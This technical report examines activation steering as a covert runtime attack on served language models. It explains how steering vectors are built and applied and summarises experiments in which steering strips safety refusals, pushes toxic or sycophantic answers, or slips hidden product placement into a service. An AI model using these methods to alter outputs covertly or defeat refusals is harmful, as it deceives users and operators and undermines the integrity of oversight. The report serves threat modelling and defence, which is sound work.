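# Activation steering as a runtime attack: why checks on model weights miss it and what can detect it

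## Weights, activations and the system that serves a model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. It leaves the model's stored files unchanged, so a security check that examines only those files will find nothing wrong. Researchers use steering to study models and to make them more truthful or less biased, but anyone with access to a running service can use it to change that service's answers without telling its users or even its owner.

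### From checkpoint to answer

A large language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that its developer sets by training the model on text and then saves in a set of files called a checkpoint. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 20.9 billion weights and a 12.8 GiB checkpoint for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

When a service starts, its software copies the checkpoint from disk into the memory of a graphics processor, where the weights stay unchanged while the service handles requests. When a user sends a question, the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (201,088 entries for gpt-oss-20b). The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token (2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-20b). This list is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector that every later stage of the model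 reads and adds to.

The vector then passes through 24 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second block, which processes each token separately. Both work the same way: the block takes a rescaled copy of the vector, combines it with the block's own weights, and adds the result back:

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \text{block}(h_{\text{before}})$$

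Because each layer adds to the residual stream vector instead of replacing it, anything added at layer 10 is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. In gpt-oss-20b, the vector also affects which weights process a token. The second block of each layer holds 32 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router uses the vector to score them and picks four. As a result, only about 3.6 billion of the model's 20.9 billion weights process any one token.

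After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(z(w))}{\sum_{v} \exp(z(v))}$$

The sampler, a separate piece of software, then picks a token. It usually draws at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest candidates. At temperature zero, it always takes the top one. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of them. Other open models of this type have much the same design but differ in size. In the 18 models that *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers, the vector holds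 between 2,880 and 8,192 numbers and there are between 24 and 80 layers.

The weights are stored, and a request does not change them. The activations, meaning the residual stream and all the intermediate results inside the blocks, exist only during the run. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b produces 2.88 million residual-stream numbers at the end of every layer. The software overwrites most activations almost at once and keeps some in a cache while it generates the answer. Unless someone has arranged to log them, none are left to inspect afterwards. Steering changes the activations partway through the pass, whereas fine-tuning, the usual way to change a model's behaviour, rewrites the weights.

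### The model and the deployed system

The serving stack is all the software, configuration and hardware that turns the weights stored in a checkpoint into the answers a user sees. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, argues that people who test a commercial chatbot routinely mistake this whole system for the model inside it. Camargo writes the output of a deployed system as a function of eight components. The base model, fine-tuning on examples, and training on human preferences end up in the weights. The other five can change an answer without changing the weights.

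| Component | What it does | What it leaves in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Puts the operator's instructions ahead of the user's message | Hidden text, which users sometimes manage to extract |
| Retrieved text | Adds documents that the software has looked up | The documents, whose content may show in the answer |
| Activation changes | Alter the model's internal numbers during the forward pass | Nothing |
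| Score changes | Raise or lower the logits before sampling | Nothing |
| Sampling settings | Govern how the sampler picks from the probabilities | Nothing |

None of these is suspicious in itself. Nearly every commercial chatbot has a system prompt. Score changes also have a legitimate use in watermarking, where the server makes the model favour a pseudorandomly chosen set of tokens so that software can later recognise the text as machine-made. Camargo cites SynthID-Text, a watermarking scheme designed for large-scale use, as proof that a production service can keep doing this without spoiling the text.

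The stack can also change answers by accident. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the trouble to three infrastructure bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems, even though it had full access to its own machines and nobody was trying to hide anything.

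Camargo's distinction implies that a statement like "model X is biased" may be incomplete, because the same checkpoint can behave differently across providers, regions, price tiers or dates if the software around it differs. An auditor who sees only the answers cannot in general tell which component produced a bias.

### Integrity, and what the attacker may touch

Computer security has three aims: confidentiality (keeping secrets), availability (keeping systems running) and integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. The definition explicitly covers the infrastructure that runs the model, as well as the weights and training data. Unauthorised steering is therefore an integrity attack under this definition.

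Activation steering is missing from Banerjee and Aarne's list of attacks. They give the highest priority to poisoned training data and a lower one to direct edits to the weights, which they consider fairly easy to spot. But they worry about model swaps, in which an attacker replaces the genuine weights with a doctored set. Against swaps they recommend checksums and signed checkpoints, and in a separate essay Banerjee adds that operators should regularly check the deployed weights against a reference hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. This is sound advice against swaps, but a hash can't detect an attack that leaves the weights unchanged.

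This report's threat model, or set of assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, is that the attacker can alter the running process, or a file the process loads, but does not change the checkpoint. It excludes prompt tricks by ordinary users, poisoned training data and edited weights.

Attackers usually interfere with the process through a forward hook, a function that the serving software calls between layers and that can read or change the activations passing through. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, assume an attacker who controls one compromised component of a provider's serving stack and can install such hooks. Their target is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out positions over many passes instead of writing from left to right, but the attacker's place in the stack would be the same for any model. This attacker can read activations,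 add limited offsets to them and see the probabilities of candidate answers, but cannot inspect the weights or retrain anything. *Activation Surgery* (2026) assumes an attacker with much broader access, to the weights, the runtime environment and every intermediate result. It also points out that engineers already use hooks to log hidden states, measure delays and customise decoding, so finding a hook on a server does not by itself prove an attack.

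An attacker can instead supply a file and let the victim load it. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that steering attacks generally need direct access to the inference process or the hidden states. To get around this, it explores hiding the intervention in a sparse autoencoder, an add-on that researchers share for decomposing activations into more interpretable parts. Whoever installs the add-on gives the attacker the access, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the system.

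### Four actors and their victims

An outside attacker has no legitimate role in the service and must either break in or publish something that the operator will install. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who works as an ordinary developer of steering plugins, using public knowledge and consumer-grade equipment. The plugin does the safety job it advertises but also inserts favourable mentions of a chosen brand into shopping advice. The attacker deceives the operator who installs the plugin, the platform that hosts it and the users who take the advice. Defenders have the best prospects against an outside attacker, because the operator owns the machines, can inspect the running process and wants to find any tampering.

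Insiders already have access, and they deceive their employer as well as its users. An employer can monitor them through access controls and logs, but only to the extent that the insiders don't run those controls. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because senior people can often override security measures and pass off unusual access as business need. The distinction between insiders and outsiders is also not always clear, since foreign intelligence services, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely attackers on AI integrity, recruit company staff.

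A dishonest provider steers the model it serves and conceals this, so the victims are its customers, auditors and regulators. Camargo sketches two versions. In the first, a government requires providers to favour an official framing of certain topics. In the second, which the paper calls Probability Placement, an assistant that looks neutral favours a paying company's products. The provider's own monitoring does not protect the victims, because the provider controls the logs and decides what anyone else may see. Customers and auditors can test the answers, but to learn more than the answers reveal, they need evidence that the provider cannot fake, which is much harder to get.

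Someone who steers an open model on their own machine to get answers it would otherwise refuse to give deceives nobody. *Activation Surgery* counts local workstations and self-hosted servers among its realistic settings. No defender can monitor this person. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its model card when discussing fine-tuning, saying that once it has released a model's weights, it cannot add further safeguards to the copies or revoke access to them. If this person puts the steered model online for others to use, they become a provider, and whether they are an honest one depends on what they disclose.

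Researchers disagree about whether money would motivate these attacks. Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off their list of leading threats, arguing that attacks on integrity are technically demanding and pay poorly compared with ransomware or data theft. Yan and colleagues base their whole scenario on commercial gain. They probably disagree because they have different attacks in mind. Corrupting the training of a frontier model is expensive and uncertain, while a plugin is cheap to make and distribute, so the argument from cost looks weaker for steering than for data poisoning. The plugin experiments do not show whether covert product placement would earn much.

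### Real cases

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of malicious activation steering in a live service. A web search for one returns research papers. Yan and colleagues tested their plugin in the laboratory and cite no real victim. Camargo says the argument concerns what is technically feasible and does not establish that any major provider secretly steers its model for political or commercial ends. Banerjee and Aarne's real-world example is an attack through training data, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that was later used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model.

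The closest confirmed case of tampering with a serving stack involved the system prompt. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised modification, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the company admitted someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. An insider had therefore changed the answers of a widely used model by editing its instructions, without retraining it.

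The Grok case shows that an insider attack is realistic, but also that an insider may have little need for steering when a few lines of text are enough. The change was noticed because it was clumsy, and a subtler one might have lasted longer. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who tested Grok that week, thought the topic came up far more often than whoever made the change had intended.

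The absence of confirmed steering cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Steering leaves no altered checkpoint, and Banerjee says of sabotage in general that victims are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. After the Grok incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could review every change. Publishing them makes another prompt edit easier to catch, but would not reveal a change to the activations.

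## How activation steering changes an answer

Steering starts with a direction, a list of numbers that represents some property of the text, such as formality or cheerfulness. The list is as long as the model's residual stream vector. Anyone who can run the model and record its activations can find a direction, usually without any training.

### Finding a direction

Take informal wording as the property. A researcher collects two sets of texts that match as closely as possible in everything except formality, runs them through the model, and records the residual stream vector at one layer, often at the last token of each text. The average for the informal set minus the average for the formal set gives the direction:

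$$d = \text{mean}(h_{\text{informal}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{formal}})$$

Features the two sets share, such as topic or length, add the same amount to both averages, so they cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other. Quirks of individual texts do not cancel, but they matter less as the sets grow. Researchers call this method difference in means and its result a contrastive vector. Rescaling the vector to length 1 lets a separate number set the steering strength.

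Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, trace the idea to image generators, where by 2016 researchers could make a face smile by moving the model's internal numbers along a "smile" direction. They applied it to language models using only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued some other text. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90% in GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards.

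Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) independently steered smaller parts of the model in *Inference-Time Intervention*. An attention block consists of many attention heads, which work in parallel and each add to the residual stream. For each head, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. Most probes did little better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time on answers it had not seen. They then shifted the outputs of only the most informative heads in the direction associated with true answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, this raised the share of truthful answers given by Alpaca, an open model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

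Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* (2023). A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into two steps, reading and control. Reading finds a concept in the activations that contrasting inputs produce, and control uses the result to change the model's behaviour.

A vector made from one pair of prompts is noisy, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, with one letter standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The researchers recorded the activations at that letter and averaged the differences between the two prompts, a method called difference in means. Making a vector took less than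 five minutes on a single graphics processor. *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026) still uses difference in means to build its vectors, and adds them at every token.

A contrastive vector requires someone to choose the property in advance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement with a sparse autoencoder. They trained it to approximate each activation from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. The largest version had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. People worked out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

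Templeton and colleagues also compared contrastive vectors with features in seven cases where steering with a feature had worked. The contrastive vectors did as well in two cases and had no useful effect in the other five. Each vector came from only one or two examples, which put the contrastive method at a disadvantage, and the researchers judged the results by eye. They expect contrastive vectors to match or beat features with more data.

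### Addition, removal and clamping

The simplest way to use a direction is to add it to the activation:

$$h' = h + s\,d$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream vector for one token and $s$ is the strength. A positive $s$ pushes the model towards the property, and a negative $s$ pushes it away. The software repeats the addition in every forward pass, so it affects each new token of the answer. Turner and colleagues compare the added vector to a "virtual" bias term, a constant that acts as if the model had learned it.

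Removal takes out the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - a\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

The dot product $h \cdot d$ multiplies the two vectors number by number and sums the results. When $d$ has length 1, this sum measures how much of the property $h$ contains. Setting $a$ to 1 removes all of it, and a smaller $a$ removes a fraction.

Clamping holds the property at a fixed level $c$, whatever its level was before:

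$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot d)\,d$$

In a toy model, the residual stream has only two numbers, which serve directly as the scores of the formal word "children" and the informal word "kids". Suppose the average activation is (1.9, 2.0) for informal texts and (1.3, 1.2) for formal ones. Subtracting the formal average from the informal one gives $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, which already has length 1.

For a token with $h = (2, 1)$, the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives "children" a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or 73%. Adding $6d$ changes the scores to (5.6, 5.8), and "children" falls to 45%. Both scores rise, but the score for "kids" rises by 0.2 more per unit of strength and overtakes the score for "children". To remove the direction from $h$ instead, we compute $h \cdot d = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$ and subtract $2d$. This leaves (0.8, −0.6) and raises "children" to 80%.

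A second token, which starts at (0.8, −0.6), contains no informality at all, because its dot product with $d$ is zero. The operations affect it differently:

| Operation | First token | "Children" | Second token | "Children" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 73% | (0.8, −0.6) | 80% |
| Add $6d$ | (5.6, 5.8) | 45% | (4.4, 4.2) | 55% |
| Remove $d$ | (0.8, −0.6) | 80% | (0.8, −0.6) | 80% |
| Clamp at 8 | (5.6, 5.8) | 45% | (5.6, 5.8) | 45% |

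Removal doesn't change the second token because it subtracts a multiple of $h \cdot d$, which is zero for that token. Addition doesn't use $h \cdot d$, so it moves every token by the same six units, whether the text was already informal, formal or about something else. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation, since the final behaviour then depends on the starting level as well as on the chosen strength. Clamping corrects for the starting level, so both tokens in the toy model end up at the same point.

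Removal also affects tokens that point away from informality. Their dot product with the informality direction is negative, and removal raises it to zero, so an operation meant to make the text less informal makes the most formal tokens slightly less formal. Vu and Nguyen (2025) note in *Angular Steering* that removal fails where such negative values carry meaning.

Clamping a learned feature takes one more step. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the part that the sparse autoencoder can reconstruct and the remaining error. They set one feature to the chosen level, rebuilt the first part and added the error back unchanged. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so discarding the error would remove up to 35% of it and damage the model for reasons unrelated to the feature. The net effect of clamping is to add the feature's direction to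 the activation, multiplied by the change in the feature's level.

They set each feature to a multiple of the highest value it had reached on ordinary text. One feature responded to code that performs addition. When they clamped it to five times its maximum and gave the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 instead of 2. It also falsely explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs, so a reader who relied on the explanation would have found it consistent with the answer. Another feature responded to bugs in code. When they clamped it to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, the model was given a broken program and predicted the output that a working one would have produced.

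### Steering only when a condition is met

Plain addition affects every request. Someone who steers a model to refuse dangerous questions will therefore also make it refuse harmless ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) deals with this by using two vectors. A condition vector $c$ detects the kind of request, and a behaviour vector $d$ changes the answer. In its simplest form, the rule is:

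$$h' = \begin{cases} h + s\,d & \text{if } h \cdot c > t \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is a threshold. A publisher could use such a rule to make its assistant informal in conversations about sport and leave it formal elsewhere. It would find the condition vector by contrasting texts about sport with texts about other subjects, and the behaviour vector as before. Once a request meets the condition, the software steers every token of the answer without repeating the test.

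Another version, described in Vauban's *Steering* (the documentation of a software tool), checks the activation more often. It compares the activation with several thresholds as the model writes and steers more strongly as the value rises. Vu and Nguyen's variant uses no separate condition vector and changes only the activations that already point towards the target property.

All these versions depend on a well-chosen threshold. If it is too low, the software steers requests it should leave alone, and if it is too high, it misses some of its targets. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* reports that results are highly sensitive to such settings. When the threshold works, requests that aren't targets get exactly the answers the unmodified model would have given, so someone who asked the publisher's assistant only about cooking would see nothing unusual.

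### Which behaviours respond

Steering does not work equally well for everything. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They made a contrastive vector for each from 200 examples and added it at one middle layer. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly the behaviour showed, how coherent the text was and how well it kept to the question. For comparison, they also told the same model in its prompt to adopt the behaviour. The average scores for the behaviour itself were:

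| Type of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering gave mixed results on the fifth type, formatting habits. It could make the model use double spacing, but it often did worse than a plain instruction at making the model write in capital letters.

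Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. A vector for Marie Curie may shift the tone, but it doesn't add the facts about her life that a convincing impersonation needs. This is plausible, but the behaviours rank differently in another experiment in the same paper. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, stock characters and formatting habits peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner. Only the public figures did badly in both experiments. The paper's evidence for a limit on impersonation is therefore stronger than its evidence for a general divide between disposition and knowledge.

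The study also covers only one model and one layer, so other layers or larger models might respond differently. Bas and Novak warn that an AI judge may score caricature highly. Even for this one model, they could not predict from a vector whether it would work. The gap between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the result (−0.045 across the 50 behaviours), so they had to try each vector.

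The form of the test also matters, because a behaviour that looks hard to steer in multiple-choice answers may still change when the model writes freely. Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 Chat, an older Meta model, and measured the average probability it gave to the multiple-choice answer that matched each behaviour. For hallucination, adding the vector raised this probability from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. For sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, adding the vector made almost no difference (0.63 before and 0.60 after). Yet when they let the 7-billion-weight version write freely, a sycophancy vector made it praise a user's plan to eat nothing but dessert.

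When the same study combined steering with a system prompt that told the model to do the opposite of hallucinating, the vector still raised the hallucination score from 0.47 to 0.68. A prompt can weaken steering's effect but does not reliably cancel it.

### What too much strength does

Stronger steering makes the target behaviour more pronounced up to a point, but too much makes the answer incoherent and irrelevant. Bas and Novak found that scores for the target behaviour rose at low strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased, to nearly zero at the highest strengths. Across all their trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. The two models they prompted instead averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. The averages for steered answers seem to include trials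 at excessive strength. If so, they overstate the damage that a carefully tuned vector would do.

Gentler steering can do little damage to a model's performance. Panickssery and colleagues saw no significant drop on 570 general-knowledge questions, although larger multipliers made the text visibly worse. Turner and colleagues measured both toxicity and disfluency when they steered two models away from toxic language. In OPT, an older model, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. In the newer LLaMA-3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, and disfluency rose only from 6.3 to 6.7. Li and colleagues scored how informative answers were as well as how truthful, because a model can avoid saying anything false by declining to comment. They found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness that depended on the strength of the steering.

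The toy model shows one way the damage can happen. We can add a third word, "and", with a score of 3 that the direction does not change. Before steering, "and" has a probability of 67%. Adding $6d$ raises the scores of "children" and "kids" so much that the probability of "and" drops to 3%, even if the sentence needs that word.

The other likely cause is that a large addition removes most of the differences between tokens inside the model. Each block reads a copy of each token's vector rescaled to a standard length, so it responds mainly to the vector's direction. Two tokens at (2, 1) and (−1, 2) point at right angles to each other, so the block receives quite different inputs. After an addition of $60d$, they are at (38, 49) and (35, 50), less than three degrees apart, and the later blocks receive nearly the same input for both. This fits what Templeton and colleagues saw when they clamped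 features to about 100 times their maximum, in either direction. The model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They usually worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the right level differed from feature to feature.

The right steering strength varies by layer, because activations tend to get longer as they pass through the model. A push that overwhelms the activation at an early layer may have little effect at a late one. Vu and Nguyen avoid this problem by rotating the activation towards or away from the target direction within a fixed plane, which keeps its length the same. In their tests on models with 3 to 14 billion weights, this gave smooth control with little loss of general ability. Building the vector from more examples also helped in Bas and Novak's tests of a vegan persona, where it allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent.

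### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, the public could talk to a steered commercial model for 24 hours. On 21 May, Templeton and colleagues had published features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, using the version Anthropic then had in production. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers clamped it to ten times its maximum activation in their experiments, the model described itself as the bridge.

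Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced the public version later that week. Visitors to the company's ordinary chat site could click a bridge logo to talk to the model with the feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, describes asking for names for a pet pelican. The model first suggested "Golden Gate", saying it would suit the bird's "striking orange color".

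Anthropic changed Claude's activations. It stressed that it had not fine-tuned the model or added a system prompt telling it to pretend to be a bridge. The demonstration shows that a provider can steer a production model and serve the result to the public through its normal website. It is much weaker evidence about secret steering, because Anthropic had full access to its own system, users knowingly chose the altered version, and the bridge turned up in so many answers that the change was obvious.

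## What steering attacks have done in experiments

The Golden Gate demonstration was harmless, but other researchers have steered models, mostly open ones that they ran themselves, towards false, abusive or dangerous answers. They usually target a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils under attack.

### An early attack on two chat models

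In *Trojan Activation Attack* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Wang and Shu considered an attacker who has an open model but cannot afford to retrain it. They built their steering vectors from the difference in activations between a safety-trained model's answers and a less restrained model's bad answers. In their scenario, the attacker adds the vector and offers the steered model to the public through a web service or a model-sharing site.

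They attacked the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, another open chat model, and compared each with its unsteered self on four public test sets. With open-ended prompts, the results were:

| Measure | Llama 2, unsteered | Llama 2, steered | Vicuna, unsteered | Vicuna, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers | 65.5% | 55.3% | 29.4% | 25.2% |
| Toxic answers to prompts about minority groups | 2.7% | 83.0% | 35.3% | 94.4% |
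| Average sentiment towards people and groups (−1 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 75.6% | 48.3% | 81.9% | 1.7% |

Steering almost eliminated the models' refusals to write abuse but reduced their truthfulness much less. Wang and Shu also attacked the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the truthfulness test, and scores fell by about 10 to 11 points at every size.

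Wang and Shu counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which makes their refusal figures less reliable than they look. An answer without such a phrase counts as a successful attack even if it is useless. Wang and Shu acknowledge this problem. When they asked the steered model for code to write spam emails, it produced code of poor quality.

They also compared steering with attacks that add text to the prompt. The best of these cut refusals to 16% on Llama 2, well below the 48.3% that steering achieved, and to 2% on Vicuna, about the same as steering. This comparison is rough at best, because the two sets of figures probably come from different tests. Llama 2 reportedly refused 99% of requests under the weakest prompt attack, but only 75.6% under no attack.

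### Random directions and learned features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a vector has to be designed for harm to cause it. They used models with 3 to 70 billion weights and JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Without steering, the models refused every request. Adding vectors that pointed in random directions raised the rate of harmful answers to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The paper's numbers differ between versions, and these are from the second, dated February 2026.

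The largest test used 1,000 random directions on all 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 4.6% of the trials and Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, in 3.8%. The steering was moderate, lowering Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge test by less than 1%. Compliance varied widely between requests. Llama complied in 13% of trials with requests about fraud but in only 0.1% of trials with requests for sexual content.

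How much these rates matter depends on who is steering. Someone running a model at home can try a new direction whenever the model refuses. If each try had an independent 13% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 tries succeeds would be $1 - 0.87^{20}$, or 94%. At 0.1%, it would be only 2%. An attacker who inserts one fixed vector into someone else's service can't keep trying new ones for each user, so the single-try rate is a better estimate of that attacker's chance of success.

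Random directions also provide a baseline for judging meaningful ones. Korznikov and colleagues took 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B and steered the model with each. Over the full test set, the features and random directions had the same overall success rate, 4.6%, although the features did 1 to 4 percentage points better on one request. Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke at least one refusal. The paper gives conflicting counts, 353 and 668, for those that broke at least five.

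The most effective feature broke 35 of the 100 refusals, although it had a harmless grammatical label, for verbs such as "may" and "might". Features that worked on one category of request often failed on others. An operator screening features for safety would therefore learn little from their labels, and not much more from testing each on a few harmful requests.

In a case study, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B through a public service run by Goodfire, an interpretability company, using the default settings and a feature labelled "brand identity". The model gave harmful answers to several requests, often after a disclaimer or a claim that the scenario was fictional. The effect can therefore occur outside the researchers' own set-up, but the case study can't be used to estimate how often, because they picked a feature that had already worked well and published only a few examples.

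Korznikov and colleagues then combined random directions that had all worked on one request into a single vector and tested it on the other 99 requests. On average, the combined vector quadrupled the success rate of random steering. The rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3 7B and doubled to 50.4% on Llama 3.1 70B, but on Qwen2.5 32B the combined vector did worse than random ones. They had chosen the steering strength that produced the most compliance, so the loss of accuracy may be larger here than the small loss in the moderate test.

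### Small pushes and concept vectors

Strong steering makes text incoherent, which limits an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. *Steering in the Shadows* (Xu, Abaimov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that concentrates a limited change on the layers and tokens where the model is most sensitive. The effect grows as the model writes, because every new token depends on the ones before it. The paper reports large shifts in sentiment and towards malice, hallucination and sycophancy in several open models, while the text stayed coherent and the models kept their general abilities.

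Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, looked for better directions. At each layer, they trained a predictor $f$ to recognise a concept from the model's activations. They then measured which changes to an activation would most alter the prediction:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation for the $i$-th training text, and the gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ gives how much the prediction changes when each number in that activation changes. The leading eigenvector of $M$ is the direction the predictor is most sensitive to on average, and the researchers add this direction at every layer. Unlike a difference in means, the method can use a nonlinear predictor, whose boundary can curve to fit the data.

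Researchers have steered models towards several concepts at once and towards some that earlier contrastive methods failed to reach. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards both harmfulness and Shakespearean English, it failed to refuse and wrote out US Social Security numbers in that style. Online verification services accepted the numbers as valid, but this does not establish that the model had memorised real people's numbers, since an invented number may also pass such a check.

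MIT News announced the publication of this work in *Science* in February 2026. In the later version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole and colleagues report that newer, larger models are more steerable. This finding covers steering in general, including towards harmless concepts, so it does not measure attack success. It does count against the idea that the problem will go away as models get bigger.

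### When helpful steering weakens refusals

A developer can cause the same damage by accident. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied a developer who steers a model to make it more useful. The attacker in this setup can send prompts but cannot access the activations. The researchers used harmless examples to build two vectors, one to reduce needless refusals and another to make the model answer in JSON, a standard data format. They tested both on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Google's Gemma 7B.

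Both vectors worked as intended. On 100 harmless requests, the compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON on all three models by 6 to 13 percentage points. But the models also became less safe on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, even when the attacker sent the requests unaltered. With the compliance vector, the attack success rate on Llama 3 rose from 2% to 38.5%. That harm far outweighed any possible benefit, because Llama 3 had refused only 2% of harmless requests without the vector.

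The researchers also ran three automated attacks, which use software to keep rewriting a harmful request until the model gives in. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rates were:

| Attack | Harmful requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |

The rise from 77% to 95% means that the attack failed on 20 of the 400 requests instead of 92. Success rates also rose for the other two attacks, but the evidence is much weaker. With PAIR, for example, the JSON vector added only two successes out of 50 requests.

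The result for the compliance vector is not very surprising, since the researchers made that vector by reversing one for refusal. The JSON result is more worrying because data formatting has nothing to do with safety, so a developer would have no obvious reason to test for a safety effect. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release and again after any change to the vector. In a preliminary test, they reduced the damage by including harmful prompts among the examples they used to build the compliance vector.

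In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive vectors for nine behaviours, such as sycophancy and hallucination, on six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. On JailbreakBench, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50, compared with the same model unsteered.

Such large shifts occurred only with some vectors, and mostly in combination with a prompt attack. The researchers tried two simple ones: prefix injection, which dictates how the answer must begin, and refusal suppression, which forbids the usual wording of a refusal. The average size of the change, in either direction and across all behaviours and strengths, was much smaller:

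| Model | No prompt attack | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
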